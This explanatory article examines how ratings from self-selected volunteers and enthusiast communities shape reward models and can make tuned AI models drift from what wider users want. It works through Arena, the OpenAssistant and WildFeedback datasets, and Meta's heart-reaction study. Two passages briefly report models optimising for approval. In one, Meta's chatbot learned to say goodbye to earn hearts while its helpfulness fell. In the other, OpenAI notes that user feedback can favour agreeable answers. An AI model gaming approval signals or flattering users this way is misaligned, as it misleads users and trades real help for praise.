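# Self-selected raters and the drift of models tuned by enthusiast communities

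## How volunteers' ratings shape a model

A self-selected rater is a person who chooses to rate an AI model's outputs, rather than being sampled or assigned to do so. Ratings from visitors to voting websites, members of image-making communities, and users who tap a thumbs-up under an answer partly shape how chatbots and image generators behave. Many of these raters belong to enthusiast communities, groups of people with a strong interest in a product or pastime, whose members supply most of the ratings. The worry is that a model tuned on their ratings will come to suit them and suit other people less.

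Volunteers are one source of ratings among several. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on tuning models with human feedback, Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the data behind the most popular language models. Companies publish little about how they collect this data, so outsiders can usually only guess what share of a model's ratings came from volunteers.

### From a click to a changed model

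Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the sky is blue, gets two answers side by side, and clicks the one on the left. The company stores the question, both answers and the choice. Records of which of two or more outputs a person liked better are called preference data. Developers rely on them because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because, as Lambert notes, people find it far easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. The choice only compares the answers shown, so a wrong answer can be chosen if both are wrong.

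That click concerns two answers which already exist. To get guidance on answers the chatbot has yet to produce, developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such records, so that it predicts how much people will like an output. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that gives each answer a single number, its score. Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952 that bears the names of Bradley and Terry. It gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, using only the difference between their scores r_A and r_B:

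P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance that A is chosen is 1/1.37, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%. Lambert's *Lecture 2* describes how training uses this formula. For each recorded pair, the training program calculates the chance of the person's actual choice under the current scores, then adjusts the reward model to raise that chance. This increases the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

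The formula that turns votes into scores has a term for each answer but none for the person voting. If enthusiasts cast seven in ten of the votes, the scores are fitted to that mix of tastes. A million more votes from the same crowd would make the scores more precise without changing whose tastes they reflect.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last step, reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers to prompts, one or more reward signals rate the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. This process can run without anyone reading the answers, so preferences that some people showed in their clicks can affect replies to questions none of them asked. The extent of this effect depends on how much weight developers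 give user approval relative to other signals, such as correctness and safety.

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold on a reply to leave a heart, the "Love" reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta researchers Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart. A heart rates a single reply rather than comparing two, so this reward model estimates the chance of a heart directly, without the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers then tuned three versions of the chatbot. All three gave the helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3; the heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from live users.

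At the highest weight, hearts rose by 28%. The replies became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and ended in a follow-up question about half as often. The chatbot also began saying goodbye for no reason, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. This happened because users tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, and in the training data a message with "bye" in it was twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% at the milder weight.

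Users leave hearts on about 0.1% of replies, so a 28% rise means about 13 hearts per 10,000 replies instead of 10. The experiment shows that such a rare signal can change a chatbot's manner for everyone who talks to it. It is much weaker evidence that the people who never leave hearts liked the change. Han and colleagues report that users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, but contented users would probably do both whatever the chatbot's tone.

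### Four channels

Volunteers' ratings reach developers by four main channels, which differ in who can take part and in what prompts them to bother.

Voting sites are public websites where visitors compare model outputs and vote. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which shows answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone may vote as often as they like. The site pays nothing, and LMArena attributes the votes to "intrinsic motivation". Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, point out that the votes depend on two decisions, first to use the site and then to vote. Users often don't vote. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) counts roughly 208,000 reactions across 641,277 turns of conversation on Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, so about two turns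 in three drew no reaction. Such votes are mainly used for public rankings, but they are also used for training, since LMArena gives some of its data to the companies whose models it tests, to help them improve those models.

Feedback buttons are built into the product, so any user can press one while using it. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows two answers and asks the user to pick. People respond out of momentary delight, annoyance or a wish to be polite. Meta's hearts clustered in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, which make up only part of what people do with a chatbot. Cai and Li (2025) argue in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that nothing obliges them to choose carefully and a company cannot easily check whether they did.

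In an organised rating drive, a developer asks its community to do a set task. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, held one before releasing version 8. *V8 Rating Party!* asked people to pick the more beautiful of two images by their own taste, and warned them that some images were deliberately dull or bad, to "help our system learn what new things community wants". A further round, described in *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)*, ran for one day on images containing text, in the hope of tuning the model's lettering. People take part out of loyalty to the product, and sometimes for a prize. Midjourney's prize favours paying customers who rate a great deal. Under the rules in *Complete Tasks*, the 2,000 people who rate the most images in a day each earn an hour of fast image-making, which they can use only if they hold a paid subscription.

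Other causes can also attract volunteers to a rating drive. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a fourteen-day event, open to any speaker of Basque, that drew about 1,680 people and collected 12,890 choices between answers. Most participants had a university degree, although the organisers did not require one. The researchers used the choices to compare models, not to train one.

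Volunteers do the most work on datasets that they both write and grade. The largest well-documented effort is OpenAssistant, which the German non-profit LAION began in 2022. More than 13,000 people contributed, in 35 languages. Anyone could join, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89.1% of the contributors were men and that their median age was 26. Volunteers may do such work out of an interest in AI or an attachment to a place. The contributors to World Wide Dishes, a dataset about food, wanted to share what they knew of their own homes and cultures, according to the acknowledgements in *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025).

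Hired raters also choose to take part, but whoever hires them can decide how many people to take from each country and what each of them rates. A voting site open to anyone gives up most of that control. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a labelling company paid 3,603 people in five countries between $28 and $90 an hour, and they were instructed to follow their own opinion.

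### Biased relative to whom

Whether the ratings of 13,000 mostly young men are biased depends on the target population, the people whose wishes the ratings are supposed to represent. If a publisher builds a rules helper for board-game fans and board-game fans rate it, the raters closely match the target population, and their preference for long, exact answers full of jargon correctly reflects what users want. If a company tunes a general assistant on the same ratings, that preference becomes an error, because most of the assistant's users are not board-game fans.

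Developers and researchers differ in whose preferences they want to learn. Midjourney wanted to know what its community wants. Han and colleagues were interested in the people who use Meta's chatbot, and objected to paid experts because their judgments may not match those users' priorities. Cai and Li chose the broadest population, defining the probability they want to learn as the share of all people who prefer one answer to another. The same click could therefore be good evidence of what Midjourney's community wants but poor evidence of what people in general prefer.

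Once the target is fixed, ratings can go wrong in three ways, which a small cinema can illustrate. The cinema asks visitors to fill in slips saying what it should show next month. Its target population is the thousand people who buy tickets. Of these, 30% would rather see a drama than a comedy, compared with 60% of the hundred who fill in a slip. This difference is selection bias, the gap between what raters want and what the target population wants, caused by who chooses to rate. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the slips place drama 0.41 points above comedy, while the preferences of all the ticket buyers would place it 0.85 points below. Collecting another hundred slips from the same sort of visitor would not reduce the error.

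Enthusiasts volunteer more readily than other people, even when the work is paid. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) describes a paid study advertised by a banner on a film-rating site. Of the 360 people who signed up, 51 remained in the final dataset. They had rated an average of 1,425 films each, compared with 191 for a random group of the site's fairly active users. These figures measure activity rather than taste, and people who have rated a thousand films might still want to watch the same films as everyone else.

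Intensification is a shift of ratings, or of a model tuned on them, toward stronger or more extreme versions of a quality. Suppose the slip-writers and the other ticket buyers all want drama. The slip-writers have seen many dramas, and they prefer a three-hour one with hardly any dialogue to a two-hour one. The cinema then shows the right kind of film, but a more extreme example than the other ticket buyers want. Intensification can also happen without selection bias, for instance if everybody who watches two trailers back to back picks the louder one.

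Capture occurs when a small, very active part of the community controls the outcome. If ten regulars each submit twenty slips and a hundred other visitors submit one each, the regulars hold 200 of the 300 slips and get their film even if everyone else wants a different one. Limiting each person to one slip would end the capture, but the selection bias could remain, since the 110 people who wrote slips may still differ from the thousand who bought tickets. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether something similar has happened on a voting site. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena votes it analyses don't include the voters' identities, and that one person may have cast many of them.

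People who run or study these systems hold four views about how enthusiasts' ratings affect a model. Some think enthusiasts are the best raters available, because they care about the subject and include experts whom, as LMArena puts it, "you can't hire through labeling firms". Others worry that enthusiasts' feedback makes a model drift, meaning that its behaviour moves further from what the target population wants with successive rounds of tuning, especially if developers keep retraining it on the outputs people picked. A third group thinks the problem is training on approval, whoever gives it, and can point to OpenAI's admission that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. A fourth group sees a design fault that developers can correct by recruiting, filtering or weighting raters differently, or by changing how they combine votes.

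## The case for enthusiasts as raters

There are five main arguments that enthusiasts are the best raters available. Volunteers are numerous and cheap. They ask questions they want answered. They choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote either. They care about the subject and often know it well. Finally, a community has a right to shape the tool it uses. Arena's operators make some of these arguments, although they want everyday users to vote too. Much of the evidence also comes from Arena, so it helps to know how the site works and who uses it.

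### How Arena works

University researchers opened the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any question and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can keep chatting with both until one seems better, then votes for A or B, calls a tie, or marks both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The operators also filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker by name, according to the site's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

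The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn votes into one score per model, so it can rank models that have never been compared directly. If A wins two of every three votes against B, and B wins two of every three against C, the formula gives A an 80% chance of beating C. The site shows pairs more often when the result is less certain, and the calculation gives extra weight to votes on rarely shown pairs to compensate. In a simulation based on 213,576 past votes, choosing pairs this way took 4,400 votes to estimate win rates to a set precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairs.

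The project became a company in 2025. In *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 post, Angelopoulos reports more than 10 million visitors a month, 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because the site also offers ordinary chat with a single model, which has no voting. Only votes cast while the models' names are hidden affect the public ranking, and the scores are now adjusted for the style of the answers.

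Much less is known about who these visitors are. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. Arena now describes them as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no figures for any group.

### Many people, at little cost

By January 2024, 90,051 people had voted on the site, casting fewer than three votes each on average. Chiang and colleagues compare this with a widely used dataset from Anthropic, in which 143 people account for 338,704 conversations, or nearly 2,400 each. The number of people matters more than the number of votes. Suppose the public is evenly split on whether answers should use bullet points. A random group of 143 people could easily be eight percentage points off, however many answers each of them compares, because asking the same person again doesn't show what anyone else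 prefers. For a random group of 90,051, the comparable error is about a third of a percentage point.

Volunteers are not a random group, however. If a share p of volunteers want bullet points, b is the gap between that share and the share in the target population, and n is the number of volunteers, then

typical error = √(b² + p(1 − p)/n)

More volunteers reduce sampling error but not selection bias. If 55% of volunteers want bullet points but only 50% of the target population do, a million volunteers will still give an answer about five points off. A random sample of 100 people would typically do as well. Hired raters are rarely a random sample either, so the comparison is often between two biased groups, and the larger one is not necessarily less biased.

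The votes are cheap to collect, and developers will pay for the information they provide. Angelopoulos says Arena's annualized revenue is $100 million, and The Next Web (2026) quotes him as saying that it competes "for the same dollar" as firms that supply paid raters. The votes can also train models. Arena (2026) used five million of them, together with written criteria, to tune the image generator FLUX.2-dev, which rose to second place in the site's own ranking. Visitors to the same site decide that ranking, so the result shows that the votes can teach a model what Arena's visitors like, but not whether anyone else prefers the new images.

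LMArena maintains that its voters have no "external incentive", but Chiang and colleagues write that they offered more than 50 models free of charge to encourage people to take part. Free access is an incentive, and it appeals most to people who want to try new models, so while it keeps votes cheap to collect, it probably also makes the voters unusual.

### Questions people really ask

On Arena, people judge answers to their own prompts. LMArena estimates that around 70% of each month's prompts are new, which makes it hard for developers to prepare a model for them. The prompts are also varied. When Chiang and colleagues sorted them by topic, they found 600 groups, ranging from poetry to medical questions, and the largest held only 1% of the prompts.

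Volunteers bring their own mix of questions, though, and the mix affects how the models compare. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Meta's Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python, but only 53% of the time on film recommendations. Programmers would see a wide gap between the two models and film fans almost none, even though both groups would be asking real questions. The founding paper acknowledges that the site's prompts may not reflect how people use these models elsewhere.

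Another way to get real questions is to use conversations people were already having. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started with 148,715 conversations between users and ChatGPT. GPT-4 searched these for user replies that showed satisfaction, such as "thank you", or dissatisfaction, such as "revise it", and found one or the other in about 13% of the conversations. It then summarised what each user seemed to want. In one version of the dataset, the answer that had annoyed the user became the rejected answer, and GPT-4 wrote a preferred one to fit the summary. In the other, the model being trained wrote both answers. This gave 20,281 preference pairs.

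The researchers trained three small models on these pairs and, for comparison, trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset whose prompts come from existing collections. On Arena-Hard, a test of 500 technical problems, the WildFeedback models scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 6.9 points. They also did better in most comparisons on two other tests. On fresh examples from real conversations, a Llama 3 model trained on WildFeedback beat its UltraFeedback counterpart 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8% of the time.

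The experiment compared feedback from users with feedback from GPT-4, which supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback. It included no hired raters, so it can't show that users are better than hired raters, although these gains are sometimes offered as a reason to prefer them. GPT-4 models also graded all the tests. Shi and colleagues argue that hired raters often want different things from real users, which may well be true, but the experiment didn't test it. Some of the gain may also come from the more realistic prompts rather than from the users' feedback. Signs of dissatisfaction appeared in 13,582 conversations and signs of satisfaction in only 5,447, and the researchers warn that the dataset may mostly reflect an unhappy minority.

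### Choosing without seeing the names

Star ratings depend heavily on who gives them. Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub (2024), in *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters*, analysed 4.7 million restaurant ratings on the review site Yelp. An increase of one standard deviation in a reviewer's usual generosity added 0.66 stars to a rating, while the same increase in the restaurant's average score added 0.42. The effect of generosity largely disappears when people choose between two answers, because generous and harsh judges both have to pick one.

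Comparisons also hold up better when people's expectations rise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, so newcomers with higher standards don't explain all of the rise. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

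This is good evidence that side-by-side votes are consistent, and hiding the models' names keeps company loyalty from influencing them. But voters can still see an answer's length, layout and tone, so a crowd that likes long answers can still favor them in blind votes. A ranking can therefore be steady for years and still reflect the tastes of an unusual group. Blind voting also doesn't settle whether all developers compete on equal terms. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) disputes that they do, and Arena's *our response* defends the claim.

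### Raters who care and know the subject

LMArena argues that its votes are good because they are "grounded in genuine interest". Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes by having experts rejudge 160 battles without seeing the models' names. Each battle set GPT-4-Turbo against one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, who were Berkeley graduate students, spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine. Visitors agreed with an expert between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79.4% or 89.8% of the time, depending on the weaker model.

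Those figures are high partly because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles, which made agreement easy. Visitors chose it over Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time, and the first expert did so 89.4% of the time. If each had picked winners at random at those rates, they would have agreed about 75% of the time. The table repeats this calculation for each pair of judges, excluding ties.

| Judges | Agreement, Llama-2-13B battles | Expected by chance | Agreement, GPT-3.5-Turbo battles | Expected by chance |
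|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors and first expert | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Visitors and second expert | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| First and second expert | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

With so few battles, each agreement figure is uncertain by about seven points or more. The test supports the modest claim that visitors and experts pick the same overall winner when one model is clearly stronger. It provides much less evidence about whether they judge individual answers alike. The experts were also students at one of the universities behind the site, so they may have shared the visitors' tastes more than the general public would.

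Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap between visitors and experts to visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors. Arena has since studied this on a much larger scale, reporting in July 2026 that it had used automated search to check more than two million claims from about 170,000 battles. Models that visitors preferred were only slightly more accurate, and most of the top models did worse as accuracy was given more weight. Arena now offers an optional ranking in which accuracy counts for 25%. Most voters evidently don't check whether an answer is true, even if they care about AI.

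Raters who already know the answer to a question have less to check. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes a separate Arena ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users. *DSArena* (2026), which introduces a voting site for data analysis, describes similar sites for code and scientific questions. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, so in these fields an expert's vote can contain information that a casual visitor's doesn't.

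That advantage shrinks where people want different things. A novelist may notice more in a paragraph than other readers do, but this doesn't make the novelist's favourite style right for other readers. Experienced raters also tend to agree with one another more than beginners do, which could come from better judgment or from shared taste.

The Yelp study is the best evidence here that some volunteers are more informative than others. Stoikov and colleagues compared the quarter of regular users with the lowest average ratings (picky reviewers) with the quarter with the highest (generous reviewers). For each of 3,146 heavily reviewed restaurants, they drew 20 reviewers from one group, averaged their ratings, and used the averages to sort the restaurants into three tiers. They checked these tiers against Yelp's overall scores. Picky reviewers placed 59% of top-tier restaurants correctly, compared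 with 49% for generous reviewers and 24% for guessing. In the bottom tier, the figures were 56%, 52% and 22%.

The likely reason is that generous reviewers give nearly everything five stars, while picky ones use the whole scale. That makes picky reviewers useful for star ratings, but the benefit may not carry over to Arena, where everyone chooses between two answers. Enthusiasts also aren't necessarily picky, and may love almost everything. The study compared reviewers with the average rating from everyone who reviewed the restaurant, so it can't show whether picky reviewers represent diners who never leave reviews.

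### A community's own tool

Angelopoulos tells Arena's voters that they are "guiding AI towards your values", and compares voting on the site to democracy. The principle behind this is reasonable. People who use a tool every day live with its faults, and if they also work to improve it, nobody else has an obviously better claim to decide what it should be like. Board-game fans who tune a rules helper for themselves don't have to give outsiders a say in how it talks, though the fans who rate it still need to be representative of the rest.

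Arena's voters, by contrast, help developers build better models "for people like you", according to Arena's *How It Works*, but the developers release those models to everyone. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the site under the codename "summit" before releasing it. Any changes OpenAI made as a result affect everyone who uses GPT-5, including people who have never heard of Arena.

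The comparison with democracy fails at the same point. An election gives one vote to each person on a list of eligible voters, and the result governs the place where they live. Arena has no such list, lets people vote as often as they like, and influences products used far beyond the site. Its defenders can fairly reply that anyone can vote. That gives outsiders a chance to be heard, but it doesn't make the people who vote typical of those who don't.

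## The argument that enthusiasts' feedback makes a model drift

The argument for drift is that tuning widens the gap between raters, such as Arena's voters, and other people, so a developer can't measure the gap once and allow for it. For example, the users of an image generator who like the most dramatic pictures may also be the keenest users and rate the most. If the developer tunes the model on their ratings, its pictures become more dramatic, and some people who wanted plainer pictures stop using it. The next ratings then come from an even keener group, and tuning on them makes the pictures more dramatic still.

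The argument draws on older work about customers, cults and discussion groups. It tends to treat three causes of intensification as one: moderate users leave, the tastes of those who stay change, or discussion hardens their opinions. In each case this year's raters want more drama than last year's did, but the remedies differ. Winning back moderate users would help if they have left, recruiting newcomers might offset a change in long-standing users' tastes, and collecting votes before people see one another's opinions would limit the effect of discussion.

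### Five groups of users

Suppose the image generator has 500 users in five groups of 100. Group 1 prefers pictures of strength 1, group 2 strength 2, and so on up to group 5. The model starts at 3, the average preference. In each round, some users rate, and the developer moves the model to those raters' average preference. Anyone whose preference is then more than 2 points from the model leaves for good.

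Let the chances of rating be 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25% for groups 1 to 5. On average, 55 people rate in the first round, 25 of them from group 5 and only one from group 1. The model moves to

(1×1 + 4×2 + 9×3 + 16×4 + 25×5) / 55 = 225/55 = 4.09

Group 1 is now 3.09 points away and group 2 is 2.09 points away, so both leave. The next round's 50 raters come from groups 3, 4 and 5 and move the model to 216/50, or 4.32. Group 3 is only 1.32 points away, so nobody else leaves and the model stops there.

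The table compares this case with two milder ones. Its last two columns give the average distance between the model and what people want, a rough measure of dissatisfaction. This distance starts at 1.20 in every case.

| Chance of rating, groups 1 to 5 | Model after one round | Groups that leave | Model stops at | Distance, remaining users | Distance, all 500 original users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
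| 1, 4, 9, 16, 25% | 4.09 | 1 and 2 | 4.32 | 0.77 | 1.59 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5% | 3.67 | 1 | 3.86 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| Equal for all | 3.00 | None | 3.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

When all users are equally likely to rate, the model doesn't move, so unequal participation starts the drift. Departures make it worse, but in the steepest case the model moves 1.09 of its total 1.32 points before anyone has left. A developer who watched only for departing users would therefore notice the problem late.

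A developer who surveyed only current users might not notice the drift. In the steepest case, the average distance among remaining users falls by about a third because the least satisfied people have left, but across the original 500 it rises by about a third. If the model is meant to serve everyone who once wanted to use the generator, it has got worse while its satisfaction figures have improved.

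Drift can also stop by itself, as it does here within two rounds, although a model that retrains on its own outputs may behave differently. Where it stops depends on how much distance users will tolerate. With a tolerance of 2.2 points, group 2 would stay and the model would stop at 4.15. With a tolerance of 1 point, group 3 would also leave and the model would stop at 4.61.

### Who leaves first

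*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of how people respond to a worsening product. Dissatisfied customers can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When customers leave, the firm loses money but doesn't learn what went wrong. It learns more from complaints, but complaining takes effort, and loyal customers are more willing to stay and try. Rating a product is a form of voice that takes little effort, and people stop doing it when they leave.

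Hirschman's main worry doesn't fit the drift argument well, though. He thought the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave when a product declines, so the firm loses its best critics. Enthusiasts might be the first to abandon an image generator whose pictures had become dull, leaving less enthusiastic users to supply the ratings.

Another part of Hirschman's book fits better. People with nowhere else to go have the most reason to complain, and Hirschman thought this helped explain how committed conservatives got the Republican Party to nominate Barry Goldwater for president in 1964. Someone who wants an ordinary picture can get it from many generators, while a fan of one generator's look has good reason to stay and keep rating. Whether moderates or enthusiasts leave first depends on how the product has changed and what its rivals offer.

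In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) compared a group of believers whose moderates leave first to a cloud of trapped atoms, which physicists can cool by letting the fastest atoms escape. Each escaping atom takes more than the average energy, so the average energy of the rest falls. Similarly, when a cult's prophecy fails, the sceptical members may walk out first. Their departure removes a restraint on the others and makes the group more fanatical on average, even if no remaining member has changed their mind.

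The essay gives the example of a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to enhance human abilities. A small left-wing faction insulted the list's libertarians until most of them left and most of the rest stopped posting, and the remaining group shifted to the left. Those who stopped posting matter as much as those who left, because a developer also loses the ratings of someone who keeps using a model but stops rating its responses.

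These are anecdotes, and the failed prophecies may not need this explanation. In a 2011 Slate article, quoted in a reader's comment under Yudkowsky's post, Vaughan Bell reported that most such groups in later studies made only minor adjustments to their beliefs and that none zealously recruited new members. A group's average view still becomes more extreme whenever its moderates leave first, but cults are weak evidence that this usually happens.

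*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* also gives a reason to accept some departures. It cites the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought a science makes real progress only after its members stop trying to keep their work accessible to outsiders. A community of specialist illustrators might get a better generator once casual users have left. That would be a success if the specialists were always the target population, but not if the company still sells the generator to everyone.

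### When the raters themselves change

The five-group example keeps every user's taste fixed. Real tastes can change with experience, even for someone who never talks to another user. If every remaining user came to want 0.1 points more drama with each round, the raters' average would rise by the same amount, and the model would never stop drifting.

It is hard to tell from a site's overall ratings whether members' tastes have changed or moderate members have left. On some rating sites, people who don't gain experience tend to leave, so the average member becomes more experienced both because some members learn and because others leave. Researchers can separate the two effects only by following the same people over time. Chen and colleagues' study found Arena voters who grew harsher, which shows that a person's standards can rise, but harsher voters don't necessarily want longer or bolder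 answers.

Discussion can change people's views too. In group polarization, as Sunstein (1999) defines it in *The Law of Group Polarization*, a discussion group moves toward a more extreme point in the direction its members already leaned. Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology* reports that Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni introduced the idea in 1969, after studying 140 male secondary school students. According to Brauer (1995), discussion strengthened the French students' favourable view of President de Gaulle and their unfavourable view of Americans.

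In an earlier experiment that Sunstein describes, James Stoner asked graduate students how much risk someone should accept in twelve situations, such as leaving a secure job for a new company. They answered alone, agreed on an answer as a group, and then gave their private opinions again. Twelve of the thirteen groups moved toward more risk. Of the private opinions, 39% became riskier, 16% became more cautious, and 45% stayed the same. On other questions, such as whether to marry, groups moved toward caution. Groups moved more the closer they started to an extreme, which is a reason to expect larger shifts among enthusiasts.

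Sunstein gives two explanations. In a group that already leans one way, members make and hear more arguments for that side. People also want to compare well with the rest of the group, so someone who thinks of themselves as fairly daring may become a little more so after discovering that everyone else is just as daring. Learning other people's positions without any discussion produces about half the shift. A site that shows members the average score before they vote might therefore move their ratings even if it has no forum.

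Sunstein reviews an experiment in which some participants worked at computers in separate rooms and others shared an office. The researchers emphasised group membership to some of them, for example by telling them that everyone taking part was a first-year psychology student. Opinions polarized most among people who couldn't see one another but had been reminded that they belonged to a group. Members of a fan forum are often in the same position. Discussion is a less likely cause of intensification on Arena, because a visitor who votes alone there is not in that position.

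Groups don't always polarize. Those drawn equally from two opposed camps tend to move toward the middle. Sunstein also notes that the citizens in James Fishkin's "deliberative opinion polls", who receive prepared material on each issue, don't systematically polarize. In theory, repeated meetings should push a group further each time, but in 1999 Sunstein could find no study that had tested this. He guessed that newcomers with new arguments often stop the process.

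Departures and discussion can also reinforce each other. Sunstein warned that widespread exit could greatly aggravate a group's tendency to extremism, a point he also makes in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019). When dissenters leave, the average opinion shifts at once, and those who stay then hear fewer arguments for the other side.

### The walkout at BoardGameGeek

BoardGameGeek is a site where hobbyists rate board games. In the mid-2000s its ratings favoured Eurogames, a style of strategy game that German designers made popular, over thematic games, which offer more luck, conflict and drama. Fans of thematic games adopted the name "Ameritrash" for them. According to Opinionated Gamers' *Peak Position, Part 1*, thematic games probably got lower ratings than they deserved, which led to angry arguments, a "mass exodus" and a rival website, Fortress: Ameritrash.

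In *Top Ten Eurogame News Items from 2007* (2007), a blogger who signed as Yehuda described a less direct link between the ratings and the departures. Yehuda wrote that most of the site's top 200 were Eurogames and that some members resented this. The departures came after the site's administrator banned Michael Barnes, one of the most vocal thematic fans, for incivility. Many members protested or cancelled their membership, and withdrew years of contributions.

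Matt Thrower, who founded the rival site with Barnes, writes in The Fortress' *The Founding of the Fort* that they had planned it well before the ban and that the timing of its launch, just afterwards, was a coincidence. It then became a refuge for people who disliked how BoardGameGeek treated its critics. Thrower's first post there complained about the dominance of Eurogames in "best games" charts. Thematic fans had complained for months, which Hirschman calls voice, and some left, which he calls exit, when BoardGameGeek silenced their best-known advocate.

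The accounts don't say how many people left, so nobody can tell how much their absence changed the ratings. If departures had led to more departures, as the drift argument predicts, Eurogames should have become more dominant, but there is little sign that they did. There Will Be Games' *The Golden Age*, a partisan essay from about 2007, already reported that thematic games got more attention than Eurogames on BoardGameGeek's front page. Some thematic fans also stayed and kept rating games. There Will Be Games' *Ameritrash Game Ratings 2009* ranks games by the BoardGameGeek ratings of members who displayed an "ameritrash" badge.

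The old bias later disappeared. In 2026, Wargamer's *Whatever happened to Ameritrash board games?* found that BoardGameGeek classed five of its top ten games as thematic, whereas almost all of the top ten had been Eurogames in the 2000s. The change came partly because designers now mix the two styles, and only one of the five, *Star Wars: Rebellion*, is purely thematic.

New members may account for some of the rest. In the five-group example, if new users replaced the people who left in each round and rated before deciding whether to stay, the model would return only part of the way, from 4.32 to 4.09. To bring it back to 3, newcomers with milder tastes would have to rate as readily as enthusiasts or arrive in greater numbers. BoardGameGeek's membership did grow, but the accounts don't include figures on what the new members liked.

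Opinionated Gamers argues that a bias toward recent games now dominates the ratings, noting that eight of the nine highest-rated games in January 2019 came out between 2015 and 2017. One reader replied that the ratings now reflect whichever audience is larger, because many people who love the newest games have never played the old favourites. Others replied that the new games are better. The rankings alone can't settle the disagreement, because better games and a change in who rates them would both raise recent titles' rankings.

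## Whether volunteers want different things from everyone else

The argument for drift depends on people who rate wanting something different from people who don't. If both groups want the same things, a developer can safely rely on volunteers' ratings. But even a small difference in taste is enough to make a very large set of ratings unreliable.

### How much a small difference matters

The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the gap between the average opinion of people who respond and the average opinion of everyone. Suppose an image generator has a million users, and each has an opinion G of its new style, expressed as a number. Let R be 1 for users who rate and 0 for the rest, and let f be the share who rate. Multiplying each opinion by R keeps the raters' opinions and turns all the others into zero. The raters'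 average is therefore the average of R × G over all users, divided by f. Subtracting the true average gives

error = [average(R × G) − f × average(G)] / f

The part in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the standard deviation of each quantity, a measure of how widely it varies. R is always 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). With σ for the standard deviation of opinions, the formula becomes

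error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

If 1% of the million users rate, the developer gets 10,000 ratings. With a correlation of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1, the error is 0.05 × √99, or about 0.50. A random sample of n users has a typical error of σ/√n, which is also 0.50 when n is 4, so the 10,000 ratings are about as accurate as a random sample of four users.

A correlation of 0.05 is not negligible when only 1% of users rate. If users are evenly split between wanting bold and plain pictures, the correlation can't exceed about 0.10, and it reaches that only if every rater wants bold ones. The table shows what three correlations imply about behaviour at the same 1% rating rate.

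| Correlation | Bold-picture fans who rate | Plain-picture fans who rate | Raters who want bold pictures | Equally accurate random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.05% | 0.95% | 52.5% | About 400 people |
| 0.01 | 1.10% | 0.90% | 55% | About 100 people |
| 0.05 | 1.50% | 0.50% | 75% | About 4 people |
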